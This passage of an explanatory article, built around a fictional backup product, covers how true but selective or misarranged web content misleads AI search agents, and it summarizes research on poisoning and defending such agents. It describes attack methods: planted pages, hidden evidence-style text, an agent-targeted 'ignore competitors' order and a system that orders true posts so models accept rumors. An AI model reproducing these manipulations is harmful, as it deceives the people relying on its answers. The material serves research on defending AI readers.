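# How promotional web content misleads AI readers without stating a falsehood

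## How AI readers use web pages, and how true statements can mislead them

People increasingly let language models read the web for them. Chatbots with a search function, generated summaries at the top of results pages and research agents all fetch pages, take claims from them and write an answer. An *AI reader* is any language-model system that reads web pages and reports or acts on them for a person. A *search agent* is an AI reader that runs its own searches, opens results and writes an answer. Its *backend model* is the language model inside it.

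Many of the pages AI readers use come from someone with something to sell. People generally know when they are reading an advertisement, and they discount it. When an AI reader turns the same advertisement into a recommendation, the person who asked may never see the page. A fact-checker can catch a false statement, but the problem is harder to catch when every sentence on a page is true and the conclusion most readers would draw from it is false.

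Norvane is a fictional backup product that copies a company's data and restores it after a failure. Its maker ran four restore tests against a rival, each on six machines. Norvane won one and lost the other three. The maker published only the win, in a true sentence on its website: "In a restore test on six machines, Norvane took 35 minutes and its rival took 60."

### From a question to a cited answer

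Suppose someone asks a search agent which backup product restores data fastest. The agent first turns the question into search queries, and how much it plans them depends on the product. Microsoft offers developers a plain mode, which sends the question straight to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources, and an agentic mode, in which a reasoning model manages the search. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation for Claude developers gives an estimate of one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research. The agent's wording affects which pages it finds before it knows anything about their origin. A query containing "fastest restore" will tend to match pages that contain such a phrase, and sellers have the most reason to write it.

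The search engine then returns a ranked list. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, model each result as four fields: the address (URL), the title, the *snippet* (the short text that a search engine shows or returns under a result's title) and, where the tool can extract it, the page text. Claude's tool supplies the address, title, content and date of the last update. Neither list has a field for the author, the sponsor or whoever ran a test. The address identifies the site that hosts the page, but that is a weaker clue to who is behind the page than it seems. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, found that 15 of 22 publishing platforms tied to sites that AI search cites often or widely had only low or medium barriers to registering a new account and posting. The snippet can be an even weaker clue because,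 as Chen and colleagues note, it may come from descriptive metadata that the publisher writes, and so may contain a claim that appears nowhere in the body of the page.

Next the agent decides which pages to open, based on the few fields in the search results. OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, can search, open a page, and find something within a page. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates this decision with a test environment where a search returns only titles, addresses and dates, so an agent sees no page text until it opens something. Opening a page can also fail. In the stored search results that Chen and colleagues used, only snippet-level text was available for about 30% of the ordinary pages, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading. For those pages, the evidence is a line or two that the publisher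 may have written to serve as the snippet.

When a model opens a page, it can see a byline, a "sponsored" label or a description of the test method only if the publisher included them and the tool passes them on. A search within the page may take the model straight to the paragraph with the restore times and skip everything else. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters out irrelevant results before they reach its context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. A filter that keeps the restore times could drop a line at the foot of the page that discloses a payment. More careful reading would help with both problems, but it wouldn't reveal Norvane's three lost tests, because the page leaves them out.

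During synthesis, the model merges passages from several pages into one answer and tends to lose some of the attribution. "Norvane's maker reports a 35-minute restore" can easily become "Norvane restores in 35 minutes". Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) observe in *GEO-Flag* that a conventional results page at least shows competing sources side by side, whereas users have to take further steps to find out where a synthesized answer came from.

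Last, the agent attaches citations. Each of Claude's citations includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. OpenAI warns developers that inline citations cover only the most relevant references and that the list of pages consulted is often longer. Liu and colleagues found that Grok averaged about 52 citations per question and Qwen between six and seven. A citation shows where the agent found a sentence, but not who first made the claim or on what evidence. An answer that linked to Norvane's website for the 35-minute figure would cite its source correctly without showing what the figure is based on.

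### Lying, misleading and paltering

Philosophers usually define lying by what a person states, not by what the statement leads others to infer. Under the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. A true statement that the speaker believes therefore cannot be a lie, whatever its purpose, and neither can silence. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him last night. Mary has not lied, but she has tried to make John believe something false by counting on him to assume that her answer bears on his question.

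Some philosophers reject this boundary and count any intentionally deceptive statement as a lie, even if it is true. Under either definition, John still has a false belief. To *mislead* someone, in the broad sense, is to cause a false belief by any means. *Paltering* is misleading someone with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) places it between the better-known lies of commission, which make a false statement, and lies of omission, which passively fail to correct a mistake. A palter is active, like a lie of commission, but contains no false claim. In the paper's standard example, a used car has failed to start twice in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather.

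Sellers seem comfortable with this. In one experiment, 550 online participants played the seller of that car. Some had to choose between the truth and a flat lie, others between the truth and the palter. Participants who could palter did so more often (71%) than those who could lie (55%), even though the experimenters had given the lie a better chance of making the sale (80% against 60%). Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has faced accusations of data fabrication over other work. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where her collaborators record who handled the data, three of the four say that she took no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know. The same three say that she was involved in the survey behind the paper's figure that 52% of 184 executives palter in some or most of their negotiations. The used-car result is therefore safer to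 rely on, though it comes from a simulated sale and can only suggest what copywriters do.

Norvane's sentence is a palter that works by omission. Its maker states a true result where readers will take it as representative, and withholds the results that would correct them. Most definitions of paltering require some intention to mislead, or at least knowledge that the statement is misleading. But an AI reader cannot see the maker's intentions, and a marketing department could produce the same page through carelessness.

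People can lie to one another through machines, even though on the traditional definition nobody can lie to something they believe to be a non-person, such as a robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who enters false answers at a bank's cash machine. An AI reader is the same kind of intermediary. According to Semafor's *AI is the latest gatekeeper between brands and buyers* (2026), companies already write advertising copy for bots instead of people, but that copy is still meant to influence what customers believe.

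### Provenance and the weight of a claim

A claim's *provenance* is who first made it, what evidence and interest they had, and who passed it on. A *provenance check* establishes some part of this before anyone relies on the claim, for example by asking who collected the used-car data. The *root source* is the publication where the observation or assertion first appeared. Two reports are *independent* if neither relies on the other or on a shared origin for its information.

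Provenance matters because it changes how much a piece of evidence should move a reader. The standard measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives even odds to the claim that Norvane generally restores faster than its rival. For illustration, assume Norvane would win a given test 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If an independent laboratory announces one test in advance, promises to publish the result either way, and reports a Norvane win, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the reader should now put the odds at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the win instead comes from a vendor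 that would have kept testing until it had a win to publish, the reader would have seen such a page whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly move.

The published sentence could be identical in both cases. Even if an AI reader checks the sentence and confirms that the test took place, it cannot tell a ratio of 4 from a ratio of 1 without knowing who ran the test and what else they would have published.

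Misleading promotion falls, with some overlap, into six *attack families*, each a group of techniques that exploit the same missing check.

| Attack family | What is on the page | What the AI reader wrongly infers | Which check is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective omission | True, favorable facts, without the unfavorable ones | The facts shown are typical | What else did the publisher know or test? |
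| Unsupported precision | An exact figure with no method behind it | Somebody measured it carefully | How did anyone arrive at the number, and from how many cases? |
| Benchmark laundering | A vendor's own test result, repeated by another site | A neutral party ran the comparison | Who designed, ran and paid for the test? |
| Authority laundering | A promotional claim under a trusted name | The trusted organization vouches for the claim | Who wrote this text, and did the organization's own staff review it? |
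| Manufactured consensus | One of many pages that make the same claim | Many people reached the same view separately | How many root sources are there? |
| Circular citation | A claim with a reference to another page, which refers back | Evidence stands behind the reference | Does the chain end in an observation? |

The word "attack" is conventional in security research and does not imply that every publisher acts in bad faith. The families can overlap. If a review site copied Norvane's 35-minute result without mentioning who ran the test, that would be both selective omission and benchmark laundering.

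### The business of appearing in AI answers

*Generative engine optimization* (GEO) is the practice of writing or placing content so that AI answers mention, cite or recommend it. It grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), which tries to move a page up a list of results. In SEO, the user still looks through the list, where paid placements usually carry a label. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that GEO affects which evidence a model draws on and how the model weighs it, so promotion reaches the user as part of the reasoning and without a label. The paper gives the example of a user asking for a good office chair. The user wants neutral advice, the platform wants to give a good answer, and the retailer wants sales. The GEO firm works for the retailer.

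GEO is not inherently deceptive. A manufacturer that publishes clear specifications so that models can find them is also doing GEO. According to Wen and colleagues, benign and malicious practitioners pursue the same goal but differ in the constraints they accept.

The commercial motive is easy to see in the numbers. Google said in May 2026 that AI Overviews, its generated summaries, had 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Sia.ru's *Спрос на продвижение брендов в нейросетях вырос в 6,8 раза*, a Russian report on the rising demand for brand promotion in AI answers. In a survey of 2,600 shoppers that Digiday's *Marketers are using AI search concerns to argue for higher media budgets* reports, 61% of US consumers had used an AI assistant for shopping research or decisions in the previous three months. Chatbot links sent people to websites more than 230 million times a month as of September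 2025, three times the figure of a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal column that Mint carried. People also trust what they get. Digiday's *Inside the scramble to measure a brand’s AI visibility* cites an Adobe survey from July 2026 in which 95% of those who turn to AI rated its answers at least as trustworthy as a traditional search engine. (Some provenance is in order here too. The shopper survey comes from a digital agency, the referral count from a market-data firm and the trust survey from a company that sells marketing software, and all three gain when brands worry about AI search.)

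It is harder to establish how much of the web GEO has already affected. Chu and colleagues trained a detector on pages with known GEO edits and ran it over 10,095 pages that Google Search and a Gemini-based search had returned for 1,000 real user queries. It flagged 8.9% of them. Among pages that declared a modification date, the flagged share rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026. Chu and colleagues call these figures estimates. On their test set, the detector's false-alarm rates for AI-written and human-written pages differed by about 11 percentage points, so some of the apparent growth in GEO may be growth in AI-written text.

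Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote a research topic they had made up. The vendor published 13 posts on five public platforms, and within an hour one AI search product cited a vendor-published page. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

### Evidence instead of instructions

Security researchers have mostly worried about a different way of using web pages against AI readers. In *prompt injection*, an attacker gives a model instructions that override what its user or developer wants. In the indirect form, the attacker puts those instructions in a document the model will later read, for example as a hidden line telling it to send money somewhere. Promoters use prompt injection too. Wen and colleagues mention a Microsoft report of hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" links that steered assistants toward particular companies.

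The six families involve no instructions. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) classifies attacks on language models by whether the text comes directly from the user or indirectly through a document, and by whether it consists of instructions or data. Prompt injection covers both kinds of instruction attack, and persuasive prompts typed by a user are direct data attacks. In indirect data attacks, which the paper calls attacks by content, a document misinforms the model through bias, omission or plain falsehood. In the paper's example, one airline-ticket site tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and another promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A model can learn to recognize and refuse the first site's order, but it cannot tell from the wording of the second site's promise whether the site will honor it.

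Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish an instruction layer from an evidence layer. In one comparison, they hid text in the parts of a page that software reads and people do not see, and varied only its phrasing. On Gemini-3-Flash, the most easily misled of the 13 backend models in the study, text phrased as a command succeeded in 2.3% of cases and text phrased as third-person evidence in 18.2%. Both versions almost always failed on most of the other models, so the gap may be limited to a few models. Even so, a filter that looks for commands or hidden text would find neither on Norvane's page.

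### What researchers plant in their tests

Most experiments on misleading content use claims that the researchers made up. Chen and colleagues planted fabricated pages that favored a chosen brand or service. Bi and colleagues added material on fabricated brands to a collection of about 72,000 real pages, and Schlichtkrull wrote sixty fictional scenarios in areas such as finance, charity and health. In the best-known case outside the laboratory, which Bi and colleagues describe, the claims were also made up. In March 2026, a televised consumer-protection investigation in China invented a fitness tracker called "Apollo-9", spread fake reviews and rankings of it online, and then found several chatbots listing it among their top recommendations.

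An invented brand is useful because it has no other presence on the web, so any mention of it in an answer must come from the planted pages. The drawback is that a suspicious agent could search for independent evidence that Apollo-9 exists, find none, and stop there. That check would not rule out Norvane, because Norvane exists (within the example), its maker did run the test, and the times are correct.

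These experiments usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the AI reader endorses what the attacker wanted. In Chen and colleagues' study, it ranged from 0% to 31.4% depending on the backend model. This rate measures how weak an AI reader's provenance checks are, since any of several checks would have exposed the planted claim. It does not directly measure how often strictly true content misleads. True content might mislead less often, because an omission must overcome a real product's existing reputation, or more often, because fact-checking a true sentence only confirms it. Only some experiments in this field use strictly true material, and those are the most directly relevant to a page like Norvane's.

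## Selective omission and the arrangement of true facts

A page made entirely of true statements can mislead an AI reader in three ways. It can leave out unfavorable results, as Norvane's maker did with its three lost tests. It can leave out a claim's *scope*, meaning the version, group, place or period for which the claim holds. The published test used six machines, so "Norvane restores in 35 minutes" might be true for a small office and badly wrong for a hospital with six hundred. A page can also put true facts side by side so that the reader infers a link between them. If Norvane's website reports that the rival's service failed in March and, on the next line, that two hospitals moved to Norvane in April, many readers will conclude that the hospitals left because of the failure, although the page gives no reason for the move.

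In each case, the information that would correct the reader's impression is elsewhere, such as in the maker's files or the hospitals' account of why they switched.

### What three hidden tests are worth

In this example, the tests are slightly less decisive than in the earlier one. The better of two backup products wins any one test with probability 0.75, and the worse one wins with probability 0.25. Before seeing any evidence, the reader gives even odds that Norvane is the better product.

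As in that example, a win is the strongest evidence if the maker ran a single test and had promised to publish the result either way. Here the likelihood ratio would be 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, which makes the probability 75%.

If the reader knows that the maker ran four tests and would advertise one win if it had any, the published sentence tells the reader only that Norvane won at least once. A better product wins at least one test with probability 1 − 0.25⁴ = 255/256, and a worse product does so with probability 1 − 0.75⁴ = 175/256. The likelihood ratio is 255 ÷ 175, or about 1.46, and the probability that Norvane is better is 59%.

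Anyone with the full record should conclude the opposite. The probability of exactly one win in four is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25³ = 12/256 for a better product and 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ = 108/256 for a worse one, a likelihood ratio of 1/9.

| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Norvane is better |
|---|---|---|
| One win, in a test that the maker would have published either way | 3 | 75% |
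| At least one win in four tests | 1.46 | 59% |
| One win and three losses | 0.11 | 10% |

An AI reader that takes the page at face value is therefore 75% confident when the maker's own files support 10%. Allowing for selection lowers this to 59%, which removes most of the confidence that the page added. The allowance should grow with the number of tests that the maker could have run in private. With ten tests instead of four, "at least one win" supports only 51%. But no such allowance can bring the reader down to 10%, because the page leaves out the losses.

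The 59% figure is based on the assumption that the maker would have published only one win even if it had won all four tests. A reader who knows that the maker publishes every win can reach 10% without seeing the unpublished results, because one published win out of four then means three losses. Economists have studied this inference from silence since the early 1980s.

### Reading silence as bad news

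Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a buyer who needs a new furnace. The salesman displays a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost for purchase and fuel. He chose that chart, so the buyer has reason to wonder which others he could have shown.

In separate 1981 papers, Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman worked out what happens if buyers reason this way. Suppose every backup product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common. Each maker knows its product's grade and can prove it for free. It may keep quiet, but it cannot publish a false grade. Buyers pay according to the grade they expect.

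If every maker kept quiet, buyers would expect the average grade, 3. Makers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing, so they publish. Buyers then know that a silent maker has a 1, 2 or 3, and they expect a 2. Makers with a 3 now gain by publishing too. That lowers the expected grade of the remaining makers to 1.5, so makers with a 2 publish as well. Only makers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can safely treat silence as a 1.

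Economists call this process *unraveling*. According to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), any group of senders that the receiver cannot tell apart contains at least one who would rather stand out from the rest. If unraveling worked on the web, selective omission would do little harm, because an AI reader could count every missing result as a loss and makers would gain nothing by hiding results.

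This works only under several conditions, which promotional pages often fail to meet. Buyers may not know whether the maker has anything to hide, a difficulty that *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces to papers by Dye (1985) and by Jung and Kwon (1988). Suppose that half of all makers never had their products graded. Buyers cannot tell these makers from those hiding a bad grade. Makers with a 1 or a 2 then stay silent for good, because buyers expect a silent maker's product to be about a 2.6, which is only slightly below average.

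Publishing may also cost something, as in models by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). In the example, the maker with a 2 gains only half a grade by publishing, so it stays silent if the cost is worth more than that. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats all such obstacles as a single random cost that only the sender knows and that can even be a benefit. In that model, uncertainty about the cost can lead senders to systematically publish unfavorable news. A vendor that admits one weakness on its page therefore may not have admitted the others.

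Norvane's case most closely fits a pattern that *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds across this literature. Unraveling fails when the receiver does not know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has no more. A maker that ran only one test cannot show that it didn't run a second. If a reader thinks Norvane's maker is equally likely to have run one test or four, and believes that it publishes every win, then one published win gives a 54% chance that Norvane is better. The reader has learned almost nothing from a true report of a real test. Gaps like this are one reason lawmakers require disclosure.

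Any page leaves out most of what its publisher knows, usually because few readers would want it, so an omission is not always a sign of a flaw. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms that use personal data to decide which facts to show each customer, and identifies ways both the firm and the customer can benefit. An AI reader that counted each unmentioned attribute as a defect would reject good products along with bad ones.

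### Whether people and models draw the inference

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information chose what to disclose to a receiver, who had to act on it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

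Buyers rarely get that kind of feedback. Someone who installs Norvane may eventually find out how fast it restores data, but will probably never hear about the three lost tests. The result also suggests that many senders deliberately held back information because they correctly expected to get away with it.

The closest test of language models is MixTalk, a game from *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). One model wrote on behalf of a job applicant, an insurance claimant or someone selling a used car. This sender knew the true values of 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable, and chose which to state. A second model read the message, checked some claims with a limited number of tool calls, and estimated every attribute, including those the sender left out. Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing.

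Mahmud and colleagues call a receiver *pessimistic* if its estimates for omitted attributes fall below the average values it was told to expect. A score of zero means that, on balance, the receiver filled the gaps with typical values, as though the omissions carried no information. In the game with 12 attributes, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10, on a scale where the importance weights of all attributes sum to one. With 24 attributes, every sender left out more, yet Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0.00 as receivers.

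These low scores do not prove that the receivers were wrong. Stating an attribute carried a penalty for the sender in MixTalk, so some silence was innocent, and senders wanted inflated estimates for only some of the attributes. Receivers did react to extreme silence. As a sender, Gemini 3 Flash omitted the most and gave the least convincing justifications, and receivers became more pessimistic and harder to persuade.

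In one variant of the game, Mahmud and colleagues gave the receiver, GPT-5 mini, the true value of anything the sender stated, which made lying pointless. The sender, Grok 4.1 Fast, largely stopped fabricating and instead revealed only favorable attributes. Compared with versions that had weaker checks, GPT-5 mini made better estimates but was less pessimistic about undisclosed attributes, even though omission was now the sender's main tactic. An AI reader with a perfect fact-checker would be in much the same position when it opened Norvane's page.

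Detecting an omission usually requires another source. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) describes giving a language model other articles about the same event and asking whether a particular statement is important enough to belong in a story on the event. When there is no outside coverage, a misinformation detector in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) has a language model propose what the text may have left out, with a list of eight omission types as an optional guide. For Norvane, the first method would work if the rival or an independent laboratory had published its own tests. The second method could at best produce the right question, which is how many tests the maker ran. Only the maker can answer it, and an AI reader that gets no answer should stay near 54% or 59% and explain why.

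### A true claim about something else

A true claim can also mislead when it applies to a different case from the one the reader asked about. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, compared this kind of error with plain falsehood. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on scope, such as a state's minimum wage on a given date, and prepared three short passages for each. The correct passage gives the right answer. The out-of-scope passage gives a true answer for another year, another place or another entity with the same name. The false passage asserts that same answer for the case in question, so it supports the same wrong option as the out-of-scope passage. One of the five options was always "Insufficient information".

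Wang and colleagues gave these questions to six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the passages, they took only the questions each model had answered correctly without a passage and counted how often the model switched to the wrong option that the misleading passage supported.

| Passages shown to the model | Misled by true but out-of-scope passage | Misled by false passage |
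|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| With the correct passage, correct one first | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| With the correct passage, misleading one first | 1.4% | 38.1% |
| With the correct passage, average of both orders | 0.9% | 21.0% |

The 29.3% figure is high largely because of one model, OLMo-2-13B, which the out-of-scope passages misled 72.8% of the time. The rates for the other five models ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%. Even the least affected model abandoned a correct answer in about one case in six because of a true statement that did not apply.

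Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the effect of out-of-scope passages, but false passages continued to mislead. This is to be expected, because a wage for 2015 is compatible with a wage for 2016, and a model given both only has to match the date. A false passage contradicts the correct one, so the model has to choose between them. Leaving out scope may therefore be the easiest of the three forms to correct, if someone has published the applicable fact and the agent opens that page. In Norvane's case, nobody may have published the restore time on six hundred machines.

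In a separate task using 200 of the questions, the models recognized only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as inapplicable, even though each passage stated its scope explicitly. When shown only a passage they had judged inapplicable, the models still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. The judgment and the answer came from separate requests, so a model may not have made the same judgment while answering.

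Wang and colleagues also tried an instruction to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain. With the out-of-scope passage alone, it cut misled answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, mainly because abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. Correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. When the models had only the correct passage, the instruction reduced correct answers from 98.7% to 91.3%. "No test covers your case" is a good answer for a buyer, but a measure that counts only misled answers would not show how many useful answers were lost.

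These rates probably do not apply directly to commercial search agents. Wang and colleagues did not test larger proprietary models or let models reason before answering, and either might lower the rates. Other differences could raise them. Promotional copy may put the scope of its claims in a footnote or omit it, and Wang and colleagues expect implicit scope to be harder to detect. Their models also already knew the right answers, whereas an AI reader asked about a new product has no knowledge of its own to check the page against.

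An AI reader can also drop a claim's scope while synthesizing its answer, for example by leaving out "on six machines" when the page includes it. The same check works whether the page or the reader omits the scope. The reader compares the version, group, place and period in the question with those in the evidence, and reports any that the evidence does not cover.

### Facts that invite a false link

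*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of presentation affects a language model's verdict when the model eventually sees all the evidence. The researchers divided trial records from London's Old Bailey court into pieces of evidence and revealed them in three rounds, with the evidence for conviction either first or last. The models' verdicts were partly insensitive to the order. A promoter, however, also decides which facts to include.

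*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ACL conference on computational linguistics, describes a system called Generative Montage that combines the selection and ordering of true facts. The name refers to film montage, which creates meaning by placing shots side by side. An extended version, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), followed in November.

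The system starts with a rumor and a pool of true reports about the same event. GPT-4.1-mini plays three roles. A Writer selects reports and drafts an account that makes the rumor plausible without asserting it. An Editor divides the draft into short posts and orders them. A Director compares each post with the source records, rejects unsupported additions, and sends the work back if it does not suggest the rumor strongly enough. The posts then appear in a simulated social-media feed under different account names.

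The material came from Twitter discussions of six events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. Hu and colleagues used 4,950 factual items and 1,090 rumors labeled false or unverified in the original dataset. The target model first interpreted the feed without knowing the rumor, then judged whether the feed supported it. Each model did this five times per rumor.

In one example, the rumor was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The posts put him near the scene at the start of the attack and later reported his death. The target model concluded that he was the first to die, with a stated confidence of 0.92, though the posts did not establish the order of the deaths. The description of the two hospitals on Norvane's page can lead to a similar unsupported inference, that one event caused another because it came first.

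Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumors overall. Proprietary models averaged 74.4% and open-weight models 70.3% (70.6% in the ACL paper). The feeds clearly caused most of this acceptance. When Hu and colleagues asked three small models about a smaller set of 158 rumors with no feed, the models called between 5.8% and 19.8% of them true. With the feeds, they called between 57.2% and 89.0% true.

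Susceptibility varied widely between models. It fell with each generation of Claude Haiku, from 91.5% of the rumors accepted by Claude 3 Haiku to 76.7% by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 42.4% by Claude 4.5 Haiku. The newest model tested dates from October 2025, and rates for late-2026 agents could be lower still. The ACL paper concludes that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, but its evidence is thin. The direct test covered one event and two small models, where prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised acceptance by 3.1 and 4.7 points (the November version corrects the second figure to 6.8). The paper also reports the opposite trend in the proprietary models.

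On the Charlie Hebdo rumors, the full procedure reached 77.0% acceptance, compared with 69.7% without the Editor's ordering, 63.5% without the Director's revisions, and 26.8% for a single model given one prompt for the whole task. These variants also differed in their prompts and number of model calls, so the comparison cannot isolate each role's contribution. Still, it suggests that a marketing department that puts true facts together carelessly would mislead far less often than one that refines the arrangement against a test reader, though even the single prompt succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

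Much of a post's effect depended on what surrounded it, so removing one post would not solve the problem. In the November version, Hu and colleagues identified the post that most increased each model's belief when it appeared alone. Deleting it from the feed reversed the model's verdict for 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. But when they inserted such posts into ordinary reporting about the same event, belief did not rise consistently.

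Repeated runs and a separate judge model did not help much either. Hu and colleagues ran the same model five times and accepted a rumor only if at least three runs did. This majority vote accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumors, depending on the model family. They also gave the feed and all five reports to a judge model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, which accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. All the reports came from one feed, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The choice of judge matters too, because DeepSeek-R1-14B had accepted 76.8% of the rumors when it was the target model. A stronger judge, or one that could search beyond the feed, might do better.

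Some acceptances are less serious than they look. Some of the rumors are unverified rather than false, so accepting one goes beyond the evidence but isn't necessarily wrong. A few feeds may also have come close to stating the rumor outright. A classifier that Hu and colleagues later ran on the smaller set found a post that directly supported the rumor in 6.3% of the feeds.

### Checking the link as well as the facts

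In the November version, Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called Grounded Monitor. It takes a feed and a specific claim, and a classifier gives each post one of four labels. A post *grounds* the claim if the claim must be true whenever the post is accurate. It is *abductive* if it makes the claim plausible but can't establish it without a further assumption. The other labels are *undermines* and *irrelevant*. In their example, the claim is that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers are abductive, while a post quoting an accurate official closure notice is grounding.

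The monitor then calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1:

promotion = (grounding posts + abductive posts − undermining posts) ÷ half the number of posts, rounded up

It warns the agent if promotion is at least 0.5 and no post grounds the claim. The warning is that none of the posts establishes the claim, and that the agent should answer "uncertain" if the support is merely suggestive. All the posts stay in the feed.

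The monitor raised this warning for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of control feeds, which contained randomly chosen reports on the same events in chronological order. But when Hu and colleagues used Generative Montage to promote 80 true claims, the classifier found a grounding post in only 38.8% of the feeds, so the monitor's rule could trigger the same warning for up to 61% of them.

Hu and colleagues tested whether warnings improved decisions by giving four small open-weight models the 158 rumors and the 80 true claims. A decision was correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumor. With the monitor, accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. In a second version of the test, with invented names and newly generated feeds, it rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points.

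These gains may overstate the effect of the warnings. The models that received warnings could also answer "uncertain", which the comparison group could not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the extra option. The scoring also favors caution. Rumors made up about two-thirds of the test, so a model that never accepted anything would be right 66.4% of the time. In the version with invented names, where accuracy was higher, the monitored models scored between 68.3% and 76.8%, about 2 to 10 points above that baseline.

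The monitor also looks for support in only one post at a time. Earlier posts can clarify what a later one refers to, but they cannot supply part of the proof. If one post gives a plane's altitude at 9:30 and another gives it at 9:35, the two together may establish a rapid descent, but the monitor would still treat that claim as unsupported. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check each step of such an argument. The limitation matters less for single facts, such as a death toll, and these made up 75.9% of the rumors in this set.

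A search agent could apply the same test to its own draft answer before sending it. The draft might claim that the hospitals left the rival because of its failure, which neither line on Norvane's page establishes. For the restore test, the result depends on which claim the agent checks. The published sentence grounds "Norvane won a restore test on six machines", but it is only abductive evidence for "Norvane restores faster than its rival". A warning about the second claim would be correct, but the monitor would give the same warning about an honest maker that had run one test and won it.

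## Unsupported precision: exact figures with no method behind them

Norvane's marketing department could shorten its restore result to "41.7% less restore time". The arithmetic is right, since the rival averaged 60 minutes and Norvane averaged 35, a saving of 25 minutes. But the phrase leaves out the six machines, and the decimal place makes the result look firmer than it did in the original sentence.

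*Unsupported precision* means giving an exact figure without enough information for a reader to judge where it came from. The maker may have measured something real but reported it too exactly, published an "up to" figure that gives the best result but not the typical one, or made the number up. An AI reader that sees only the figure often cannot tell which.

### Why an exact figure looks like a measurement

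People who measure something usually get an uneven number, and people who guess usually pick a round one, so an uneven number is some evidence that somebody measured. In Entrepreneur's *88% of Pitches Get Deleted*, the head of a PR agency imagines two emails from a moving company. One calls the company a trusted leader, and the other reports that it compared 2,400 quotes with the final invoices and found that the typical move cost 23% more than the estimate. The agency head would dismiss the first email as marketing and cite the second. That is reasonable, but the trust is justified by the comparison of 2,400 quotes with invoices, and the 23% figure alone would not justify it.

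Exact figures become weaker evidence of measurement as sellers learn to add them to unmeasured claims. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of measured claims and 20% of unmeasured ones include a decimal place. A decimal then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of measurement. If sellers start adding decimals to unmeasured claims just as often, the ratio falls to 1. Some marketing advice already encourages exact figures. Texta's *The Importance of Statistics in GEO* recommends specific numbers instead of ranges, although careful writers use ranges to show uncertainty. Its model sentence credits GEO strategies with an average 234% increase in AI search visibility.

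The decimal in Norvane's figure comes from division, not from precise timing. The result is 41.666…, which can be written to any number of decimal places. If the maker had rounded the two averages to the nearest minute, the saving could have been anywhere from 40.3% to 43.0%.

To judge a figure, a reader needs to know six things about it, and Norvane's phrase supplies none of them.

| What the reader needs | The question it answers | In Norvane's case |
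|---|---|---|
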